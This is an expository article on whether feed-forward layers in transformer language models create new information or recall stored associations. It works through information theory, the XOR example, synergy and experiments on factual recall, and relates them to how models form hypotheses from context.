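# Whether feed-forward networks in transformers generate information absent from their inputs, and what this means for forming hypotheses from context

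## What a feed-forward network does inside a transformer, and what is in dispute

A feed-forward network (FFN), also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, is one of the two parts of every layer in a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. The other part, attention, moves information from one place in the text to another, and the FFN then transforms the result at each place separately. The FFN's formula is undisputed, but researchers disagree about what it contributes. Some think it mainly stores associations learned in training, which are held in its weights (the adjustable numbers that define a network). Others think it also computes properties that neither the text nor any single stored association supplies. The answer affects how a language model could form a hypothesis, since a hypothesis is something that a text suggests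 but does not state.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This starting vector, called the embedding, does not depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or money.

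From there each token position has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every attention part and every FFN computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. After L layers, the vector at a position is therefore a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + (all attention outputs so far) + (all FFN outputs so far)

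Here h_0 is the embedding. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because each component's output is added to the vector, researchers can ask how much each one contributed to a prediction. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this by adding the negative of what they read from the residual stream.

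Attention is the only route between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a sum over positions j, which in this section's notation is Σ a_ij W_OV x_j, where a_ij is position i's weight on position j, x_j is the vector at j, and W_OV is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. In "the water rose over the muddy bank", heads can add information from "water" and "muddy" at the position of "bank", which later layers can use to represent it as a riverbank.

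### The feed-forward step

The FFN acts after attention has made its addition. If h is the vector at one position at that moment, the update is

h' = h + W_out σ(W_in h + b)

W_in is a matrix with one row of weights per neuron, and an FFN typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Multiplying a row by h gives a single number, which is large when h points in the row's direction. The vector b adds a constant for each neuron, which makes the neuron easier or harder to activate. The function σ then acts on each number separately. In the original transformer, σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are the neurons' activations. W_out has one column per neuron, and the FFN's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. This is why FFNs are often compared to a memory of keys and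 values. The formula omits a second constant and a normalising step, as much of the literature does.

This formula involves only one position, and the same weights apply at every position. The FFN at "Bridge" can respond to the preceding words "Golden Gate" only if an attention head has already brought information about them to that position. The open question is what the FFN computes from the context that attention supplies.

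The function σ lets an FFN detect when two properties are both present. Suppose one number in h records whether "Golden Gate" is present, and another whether "Bridge" is, each as 0 or 1. A neuron with weight 1 on both and a constant of −1 computes ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 when both are present, and 0 when only one is. No choice of weights could do this without σ, because the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the effect of two properties together would always be the sum of their separate effects.

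Most current models use a gated variant that replaces W_in with two input matrices. Each neuron takes two readings of the stream, g and u, and its activation is σ(g) multiplied by u. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied these FFNs in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama model families and note that, at high activations, a neuron behaves roughly like the plain product of its two readings. Multiplication gives these networks an additional way to make one property's effect depend on another. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, replace the single FFN with many "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. All of these variants still process each position separately.

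### Features, and the tools for finding them

To say that an FFN adds something new, we need a unit to count, which is usually the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses that concept. In most studies the structure is a direction, and the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along it.

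*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers found a direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It becomes active when a text in any of several languages mentions the bridge, and also when the input is a picture of it. When the researchers fixed the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The changed answer shows that the direction affects the model's output and does not merely correlate with the bridge.

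Features rarely correspond to single neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly but not quite at right angles. Any one text involves few features, so the overlaps usually do little harm, but an active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions that overlap with its own. A weak signal for a feature may therefore be interference from another. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

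One tool researchers use to find features is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's vectors. For sentiment, they would collect the vectors that the model produces for positive and negative sentences and look for a direction that separates the two groups. An accurate probe shows that the vectors contain the information in an accessible form but, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, it does not show that the model uses it.

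A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that needs no labels. It expands a model's vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Because few entries can be non-zero, individual entries often, but not always, correspond to one recognisable concept. Some of the features the autoencoder extracts may play no causal role in the model.

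An autoencoder describes what a vector contains, whereas a transcoder describes what an FFN does to it. The transcoder receives the FFN's input and learns to reproduce the FFN's output from a small number of active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the quantity that training minimises:

‖FFN(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error between the FFN's output and the transcoder's. The second sums the activations z of the transcoder's features, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation. The transcoder is an attractive tool for studying whether FFNs create features because it links input features to output features.

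Transcoders are also imperfect. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies made up around half of all active features. The remaining features varied more between training runs and were less accurate at matching how the real FFN responds to small changes in its input. So it seems prudent to treat a "new" transcoder feature as a hypothesis until someone has tested it in the original model.

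Such tests usually use ablation or activation patching. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average over many texts, or its output on some other text. If the model can then no longer do a task, the component probably had a part in it. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, copying a single FFN output from one prompt to another changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "France". Both methods can mislead. Replacing an output with zero may put later layers into a state that never arises in normal use, and other components sometimes compensate for the damage, which makes the ablated component look unimportant.

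### Stored knowledge or new computation

Ellie Pavlick (2024) summarizes the storage view in *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, using the unfinished sentence "Cats like to drink". Attention moves "cats" and "drink" to where they are needed, and an FFN adds "milk" and "meow". She writes in her slides that FFNs "pull in new 'stuff'". This information is absent from the local context but was stored in the weights during training.

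A good deal of evidence supports this. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained small models on artificial text in which some predictions depended on both general word statistics and information in the context. The FFNs tended to learn simple statistics, such as which word usually follows which, while attention learned to reason from context. Ablations on the Pythia family of language models were consistent with this. FFNs also store facts very efficiently. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language models store facts at a rate close to the theoretical optimum. These results show what FFNs tend to learn and how efficiently they can store it, but do not rule out that they do other work as well.

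Those who think FFNs generate information absent from their inputs can point to how they combine features. In an idealised FFN described by Beckmann and Queloz, the input matrix and σ combine "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a feature for the bridge, which neither part would activate alone. The output matrix then adds associated facts such as "in San Francisco". Beckmann (2026) later named these operations feature combination and feature recall in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. In combination, several active features jointly determine another one, while in recall, an active feature triggers the addition of associated features from the weights.

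Pavlick's sentence shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. "Cats" might be associated with milk and meowing, and "drink" with water, beer and milk. Adding these associations together would rank "milk" highest even if no neuron detected cats and drinking together. But there might also be a neuron that does detect the combination, and the output would be the same. Only experiments on trained models can show which is happening. The mathematics of a single matrix is not enough, since Beckmann observes that one can read any matrix multiplication as combining inputs or as retrieving stored vectors.

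*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) uses the example of multiplying 43 by 78 to argue that FFNs must do all the computing, because attention can only form weighted combinations of the vectors it receives and so cannot produce a direction for 3354. The paper then argues that in practice FFNs fail to do this and rely on stored patterns instead. Its premise about attention is too strong. Each head multiplies vectors by its own matrix W_OV before adding them, which can turn them towards directions that the input did not contain, and Beckmann notes that heads recall some facts this way. FFNs may well produce most new features, but the architecture also allows attention to produce them.

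Both camps accept that an FFN is a fixed function once training ends, and that even a conjunction detector consists of stored weights. They disagree about whether the weights store only answers, or also procedures that produce the right feature for combinations that did not appear in training. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because "absent from the input" has several formal senses.

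### Hypotheses from context

The literature has no settled definition of forming a hypothesis from context. As a working definition, a contextual hypothesis is a candidate cause, rule, intermediate fact or continuation that the context suggests but does not state, and that later computation can use, weigh or drop. "Milk" in Pavlick's example would qualify as a candidate continuation if later layers can strengthen it or replace it with "water". A direction that a probe can find would not qualify if it has no effect on later layers. The definition does not address consciousness or intent, and it leaves open whether the candidate arises by recall or by combination.

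A related and much older notion is abduction, the name that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (d. 1914) gave to reasoning from a surprising fact to a possible explanation. When a surprising fact C would be expected if A were true, there is reason to suspect A. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) shows how this differs from deduction. From "everything in the bag is white" and "these balls are white", one may guess that the balls came from the bag. The guess could be false because the premises do not contain it. Deduction never goes beyond its premises, so Peirce thought abduction was the only logical operation that introduces a new idea.

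He was less clear about where abduction stops. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, quotes him describing it in one place as forming a hypothesis and in another as choosing one. The survey treats these as separate stages, generation and selection. In its example, a browser shows an error. Someone who thinks "the Wi-Fi might be down" has generated a hypothesis, while someone who picks the Wi-Fi from a help page's list of possible causes has only selected one.

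Many tests of language models supply the candidate answers. Abe and colleagues, for instance, gave models a rule and an observation and had them choose among a hypothesis, its negation and "neither". A good score on such a test is evidence that a model can select the right candidate. To learn whether an FFN generates hypotheses, researchers have to look inside the model for a candidate that the prompt did not supply.

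Even then, generation as Salimi and colleagues describe it can range from retrieving a familiar explanation to constructing an entirely new one. A model trained on thousands of complaints about dead Wi-Fi may suggest that the Wi-Fi is down through recall alone, whereas an explanation that fits only an unusual set of clues would require the model to combine them.

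## What "information absent from the input" can mean

Take the sentence "The ferry passed the Golden Gate Bridge with 43 crates of 78 oranges each." It does not give the ferry's name, and no amount of processing could recover it, so a network that supplied the name would be adding new Shannon information about the context. The sentence does not mention San Francisco either, but a model can supply the city from knowledge held in its weights. The total number of oranges, 3354, is a feature that follows from the sentence by arithmetic but becomes readable only after computation. If the product of 43 and 78 appeared nowhere in the training data, 3354 is also the answer to an unseen case, and the weights cannot have stored the answer itself.

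An FFN provably cannot add information about the context in Shannon's sense. It can supply things that are absent from its input in the other senses, but the reason differs for each sense.

### The data processing inequality

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a target Y is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which comes to 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The mutual information between a vector h and Y is the amount by which knowing h reduces that uncertainty:

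I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

The data processing inequality states that no function f of h can tell us more about Y than h itself does:

I(f(h); Y) ≤ I(h; Y)

The inequality holds for an FFN because an FFN with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same h. Anyone who knows h can therefore work out f(h), so learning f(h) as well leaves their uncertainty about Y unchanged. Someone who knows only f(h) knows no more than that, so their uncertainty is at least as large. The residual connection makes no difference, because h + FFN(h) is also a function of h. Random noise would not help either, since *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the inequality also covers random transformations.

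Attention can increase the information at a single position, as when a head adds information from "muddy" at the position of "bank". This is consistent with the inequality because the new vector is computed from the vectors at several positions and can contain only information that those vectors jointly held. Attention therefore cannot increase the total information across the prompt. The FFN takes only the vector at its own position as input, so it cannot increase the information even at that position.

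Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derived a stronger result for BERT, an early language model from Google. They assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. If so, the sentence is also a function of the vectors, and the inequality applies in both directions. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax, or anything else, as the sentence does.

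*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) later proved a version of this assumption. In the type of transformer that most chatbots use, different prompts lead to different final vectors at the last token with probability one. The proof requires smooth activation functions, randomly drawn initial weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. It does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, or models whose numbers are rounded to save memory. One can also deliberately construct exceptions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no two prompts with the same vector.

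The theorem concerns vectors that come from actual text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the parts of a transformer are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors. For text, the last FFN's output determines the model's final vector, which identifies the prompt, so the vector the FFN received must have identified the prompt too. By Shannon's measure, that FFN therefore neither adds nor removes information.

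### Knowledge in the weights

This argument treats the weights as part of a known function. For an observer who does not know them, the weights W are a second input, and the inequality becomes

I(output; Y) ≤ I(h, W; Y) = I(h; Y) + I(W; Y | h)

The last term is the information about Y that someone who already has h would gain from the weights. It can be positive because training fitted the weights to text about the world. Suppose an observer thinks the Golden Gate Bridge is equally likely to be in any of four cities, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If h represents only the bridge's name, the observer learns nothing about the city from it. If the FFN reliably adds a direction for San Francisco, the observer gains all 2 bits from its output. A second observer, who could read the city from the weights, would learn nothing new from that output.

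The inequality also applies to training. The trained weights are a function of the training data and some random choices, such as their initial values, so they cannot contain more Shannon information about the world than the data did.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) develops a theory for observers who do not know the true probabilities. Its measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the average improvement in an observer's predictions when they receive an extra variable. Processing or more data can increase it, but it can also be negative. In one of the paper's examples, two variables are independent but the observer believes that they tend to match. With two classes, if the observer gives a match a probability of 2/3 when the true figure is 1/2, using the extra variable makes their predictions about 0.085 bits worse than ignoring it.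 Similarly, if a novel moves the Golden Gate Bridge to Seattle, an FFN that adds the stored association "San Francisco" makes the prediction worse.

Training can leave knowledge in the weights that is not a copy of anything in the data. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules and games against itself. Its weights take up megabytes and contain knowledge of openings and tactics, but a short program can generate all of this, so by classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They think this conclusion is wrong and attribute it to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. Such an observer would not need AlphaZero's weights, because the rules of chess would be enough.

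### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. One of their examples is an intercepted message in code. By Shannon's measure it says a great deal about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is useless. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader can use, such as all linear probes. First they define the lowest average error that any predictor f in V can achieve:

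H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the predictor, having seen X, gave to the value of Y that actually occurred. Usable information is the improvement over the best predictor that sees nothing, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is the information a linear probe can extract. V must allow a predictor to ignore X, so usable information is never negative.

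Computation can increase usable information by doing work that the predictors in V cannot do. If V consists of ordinary ways of reading English, the coded message has almost no usable information and the decrypted one has plenty. Similarly, an FFN can increase the information usable by a linear probe by taking a property that h encodes in a complicated way and representing it along a direction. However, when Y has a fixed set of possible values and the predictors can at least match how often each occurs, usable information cannot exceed the Shannon information already in h.

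Computation can also make information harder to use. Finzi and colleagues took random rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and repeatedly updated every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates when given the starting row, which completely determines the answer. Under one update rule, the models learned quickly. Under another, they made no progress, and the result was effectively random to them. Under a third, they kept improving as they got more computing power, and learned a good deal of structure.

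### The XOR example

Exclusive or (XOR) is a simple example of a target that h determines but a linear probe cannot read. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1 along two directions of h. The target Y is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Y is 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Since a and b determine Y, h contains that full bit in Shannon's sense.

A linear probe gives each case a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and turns the score into a probability that Y is 1. Whatever the weights,

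s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The probe ought to give low scores to the cases on the left and high scores to those on the right, but the two pairs always have the same average. Since a confident mistake costs more than a confident success saves, the best the probe can do is set both weights to zero and answer 50% every time. That is no better than seeing nothing, so the usable information is 0 bits. Ordinary linear regression ends up in the same place: in the teaching notebook *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, it gives both bits a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 everywhere.

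An FFN with two neurons is enough to solve the problem:

u = ReLU(a + b)
v = ReLU(a + b − 1)
output = u − 2v

| a | b | u | v | u − 2v | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the FFN writes u − 2v along an empty direction of the residual stream, a linear probe can read the answer from that direction alone. Usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, while Shannon information stays at 1 bit.

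The neuron v is the same conjunction detector that could combine "Golden Gate" and "Bridge". The conjunction is not new to a linear probe. It was fully usable before the FFN acted, because the probe can separate (1,1) from the other cases by checking whether a + b is above 1.5. The result is different for linear regression, which can form weighted sums but cannot apply a cut-off. Xu and colleagues show that, with a suitable choice of V, usable information for linear regression is the variance that the regression explains. A weighted sum of a and b explains two-thirds of the variance in the conjunction and none of the variance in XOR. A weighted sum that includes the FFN's output explains all the variance in both. Whether a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature counts as new therefore depends on which reader is extracting the information.

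*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. One probe receives the baseline and zeros, another receives the baseline and the new representation, and the difference in their errors is the usable information added. With h as the baseline and the FFN's output as the new representation, the result for XOR is 1 bit. The corresponding Shannon quantity is 0 because h already determines the output.

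### Synergy

XOR is also the standard example of synergy, which is information that several sources give together and none gives alone. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a method now called partial information decomposition. For two sources, it divides their information about a target into four parts. Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. The parts satisfy three equations:

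I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn
I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁
I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

In the XOR example, knowing only a or only b leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so both sides of the last two equations are zero. None of the parts can be negative in Williams and Beer's method, so redundant and unique information are also zero and the whole bit is synergy.

Most cases are less clear, because three equations cannot determine four unknowns. For the conjunction of a and b, the total is 0.81 bits and each source alone gives 0.31. If we define redundancy as the smaller of the two individual amounts, 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.5 are synergistic. If we say that two independent coin flips share no information, redundancy is zero and the synergy is 0.19 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that researchers have proposed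 several definitions of redundancy, some based on contradictory requirements, and that none is best for every purpose. The number of parts also grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources. An FFN reads hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so studies that measure synergy in language models have to simplify, for instance by comparing components in pairs.

Synergy and usability are different properties. The conjunction is partly synergistic by either definition, yet a linear probe can read it perfectly well. In the XOR example, a and b already have one bit of synergy about Y before the FFN acts, so the FFN does not create it. The FFN puts that bit into a single number, so later layers can use it without combining a and b.

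### Cases and rules that training did not contain

XOR has only four cases, so a network could store an answer for each and produce the same outputs as a network that had learned a general rule. Telling the two apart requires testing cases that were missing from training, which researchers have done with XOR. Multiplication offers many more such cases. If a model gives 3354 for a product it has never seen, it cannot have retrieved the whole answer from memory, although it may have assembled it from stored pieces, such as the products of single digits.

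An unfamiliar rule is a harder test than an unfamiliar case. Suppose a prompt defines a new operation, x ★ y = 2x + y, and asks for 3 ★ 4. The rule is absent from training but present in the prompt. Attention has to bring the definition to the position where the model answers, and FFNs that learned ordinary arithmetic might then compute the result. Finzi and colleagues suggest that training leaves behind such reusable parts, which can work on data quite unlike the training data. They add that their measure of learned structure does not guarantee success on any particular new task.

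Now suppose the prompt gives only two examples, 3 ★ 4 = 10 and 1 ★ 1 = 3. The rule 2x + y fits both, but so do infinitely many others, including x/2 + 2y + 1/2. The prompt lacks the Shannon information needed to determine the rule, and processing the prompt alone cannot supply it. A model that settles on 2x + y must be relying on something from training, perhaps a tendency to favour simple formulas. The rule is a contextual hypothesis in the working sense, since the examples suggest it without stating it. Forming it would probably take both knowledge from the weights and a computation on the examples.

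### Is it only re-encoding?

One can accept all of this and still object that an FFN only re-encodes its input. Pimentel and colleagues argued similarly that if BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, it makes no sense to search the vectors for syntax, because we already know the answer. Likewise, one could say that the XOR direction adds nothing because a and b already determine its value.

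This is correct about Shannon information, but by the same reasoning a pocket calculator produces no new information. Finzi and colleagues observe that the reasoning would even apply to mathematics, since mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information. For our question, we need to distinguish an FFN that multiplies 43 by 78 to get 3354 from one that only passes the two numbers on, and Shannon's measure cannot do that.

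The usual reply is that whatever reads the FFN's output has a limited ability to extract information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, and they urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly. In their own experiments, they trained neural networks to identify parts of speech in 11 languages, using either BERT's vectors or those of fastText, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's, but the estimate for BERT was slightly lower in six of the languages, which the researchers attributed to limited training data. So even fairly powerful probes failed to extract some of the available information.

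Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed prompts exactly from the vectors at one layer. Their algorithm takes one position at a time and runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces a matching vector, but no single layer of a transformer could perform this search.

The components that read vectors inside a transformer are much weaker. Elhage and colleagues describe how every layer starts by applying a linear map to the residual stream. The final step, which turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token, is also a kind of linear probe. Suppose the next word should be "odd" when exactly one of a and b is 1, and "even" otherwise. If the last vector contains a and b only as separate directions, no final matrix can favour the right word in all four cases. It can get at most three right, and its average error in bits is never lower than if it gave each word 50% every time. The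 model therefore needs the re-encoding to answer every case correctly, and with the XOR direction present, its prediction can be essentially perfect.

The reply is weaker for the middle of the network, because a later FFN has its own neurons and could compute XOR from a and b whether or not an earlier FFN had done so. Attention is not purely linear either, since a head computes its scores by multiplying two projections of the residual stream. The limits of the final step mean that some earlier component must make XOR readable, but they do not identify which one.

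An increase in usable information does not necessarily mean that an FFN has learned something or formed a hypothesis. An FFN with random, untrained weights would usually make XOR readable to a linear probe if it had enough neurons. XOR has only four input cases, and random neurons respond to them differently enough for the probe to combine their responses into the answer. The network would not have learned XOR, and the result would not count as a contextual hypothesis unless a later layer used it.

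## Recall of stored associations and how it differs from combining features

The idea that FFNs look things up comes from a way of reading their formula. If we leave out the constants, what an FFN adds at one position is a sum over its m neurons:

FFN(h) = σ(k₁·h) v₁ + σ(k₂·h) v₂ + … + σ(k_m·h) v_m

Here k_i, row i of W_in, acts as a key, and v_i, column i of W_out, acts as the value stored under it. The better the residual stream matches a key, the more of that key's value the FFN adds. Unlike an ordinary computer memory, which returns one entry, an FFN returns a weighted sum of the values of all matching keys.

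### What the keys and values contain

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined what a trained model stores in these entries. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers picked 160 neurons at random and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of each neuron's 25 passages. They found at least one for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Neurons in lower layers generally responded to particular words, and those in upper layers to topics or meanings.

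*MemoryLLM* (2026) objects that this method is indirect. The vectors that reach a key already mix information from the whole context, and researchers have to search a lot of text to guess what the key responds to.

To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's final matrix to rank every token as a possible next word. They then compared the top-ranked token with the word that actually followed the passage that best activated the value's key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but in the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. Even in the upper layers, this leaves most values unexplained.

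In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) help explain why. They trained several language models and classified every neuron in the largest, which had 405 million parameters. Only about one neuron in twelve had much effect on the scores for the next token, and most of those were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten mainly affected what later FFNs responded to, so converting these neurons' values into words reveals little about what they do.

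Oh and colleagues also found that about 83% of values pointed more than 90 degrees away from their own keys. These neurons weaken the pattern that activated them, and the researchers do not know why training leads to this. The weakening is compatible with recall, since a value can erase part of that pattern and add an association at the same time. The pairing of keys and values also matters. When the researchers shuffled the values partway through training, each value gradually changed to suit its new key, while the keys hardly changed.

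A typical passage activates 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer. Geva and colleagues therefore checked whether a layer's prediction came from one value or from many. In at least 68% of 4,000 test passages, the top token for the FFN's whole output differed from that of every individual value in the layer.

Adding stored associations can be enough to produce this, as with "milk" in Pavlick's sentence about cats. A mixture of recalled values is therefore weaker evidence that FFNs create something new than a feature that depends on several others jointly would be.

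### How a model recalls a fact

Recalling a fact involves several layers and positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose correct completion is "Apple". They used two older language models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), with about 1,200 facts for each, and included only facts that the model completed correctly.

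The researchers first stopped the last position from attending to selected words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. So the last position seems to receive the relation before the subject.

By then the subject's vector has acquired much information about the subject. The researchers converted the vector at the subject's last token into its 50 top-ranked tokens and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose to nearly half in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of early FFNs to zero at that position, ten layers at a time, lowered the share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention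 outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

These early FFNs cannot be looking up the answer to the question, because they have no access to the question. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so nothing computed at "Music" can depend on the later words "is owned by". The FFNs there add many facts about the subject, and later layers must select one. Because later layers can use or ignore these facts, the facts can count as contextual hypotheses that the model produces by recall.

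Attention usually extracts the answer. In 68.2% of the sentences tested on GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the right answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for FFNs. Some attention heads also appeared to store facts themselves. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked the subject directly to the answer. These results depend on converting vectors into words, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is only approximate, especially in early layers.

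### How many facts an FFN can store

Suppose each of F subjects has one of F possible answers. There are F^F possible sets of facts, so a memory that can hold any of them needs at least log₂(F^F) = F log₂ F bits. For a million facts this is about 20 million bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as F log F.

Garcia and colleagues designed an FFN that grows at exactly this rate when the keys and values point in random directions. Put the other way round, it stores F = Θ(W / log W) facts, where Θ means "grows in proportion to". They started from a Hebbian memory, which multiplies each fact's value by its key and adds all the results into one matrix. If k_i is now the key for fact i and v_i is its answer, reading the memory with k_i gives

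(k_i·k_i) v_i + Σ (k_j·k_i) v_j, summed over all other facts j

The first term is the right answer, and the other terms are interference from facts with similar keys. A gated FFN can reduce this interference by multiplying two projections of its input, which lets it approximately square each similarity. A similarity of 0.1 then becomes 0.01, while an exact match remains 1. In this design, many neurons share each fact. Garcia and colleagues argue that giving each fact its own neuron, as in the simplest key-value account, would use the weights less efficiently.

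An FFN in a transformer also receives inexact keys, because attention mixes in traces of irrelevant words. The right answer's score must therefore exceed every other score by a safe margin. When Garcia and colleagues put FFNs that already stored facts into a small transformer, the transformer could not use them reliably if the right answers scored only slightly higher than the others.

They then edited facts by replacing the whole FFN with one that stored a revised set. With 10% of the facts changed, this method scored 0.999 on a measure of whether edits were correct, held up when prompts were reworded, and left other answers unchanged. The best existing method scored 0.550.

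The transformer in this experiment had one layer and had learned to use an FFN whose weights the researchers kept fixed, so the facts had to come from that FFN. An earlier paper, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), made such FFNs work by removing the residual connections and fixing parts of attention, among other changes. These experiments show that FFNs can serve as replaceable stores of facts, but not that ordinary language models use them this way.

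### Turning countries into capitals

An FFN can also help recall a fact it does not contain. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium one example question about a capital, with its answer, and then asked for the capital of Poland. They converted the vector at the last position into words after every layer. The top token was "Poland" for several layers, then changed abruptly to "Warsaw" at layer 19, when the FFN added its output.

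The researchers saved that output, a single vector o, and then gave the model meaningless repeated text such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which would normally lead it to predict "China". When they replaced the outputs of the FFNs in layers 18 to 23 with o, the model predicted "Beijing", although nothing in the text mentioned capitals and o came from a question about Poland.

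Across all countries, the vector raised the correct capital city from about 10th place to 3rd on average and put it first 21.3% of the time. A similar vector for capitalising words put the correct answer first in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense did so in 7.8%. The most common failure was that the vector had little effect, which happened in about 37% of the tests on countries. In GPT-J, capitalising words worked well, but the effects for capital cities and the past tense were weaker.

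Does the FFN recall the capital, or does it apply a "capital of" function? Suppose row e of the final matrix gives the score for "Beijing". If we ignore normalisation and any later attention, adding o changes the score to

e·(h + o) = e·h + e·o

The term e·o is the same whether h represents China or Poland. If the same vector gives Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland, the difference must come from h. Merullo and colleagues had replaced the outputs of the later FFNs with this vector, so the link between China and Beijing must come from somewhere else, perhaps the embeddings, earlier layers, or the attention layers that were still running.

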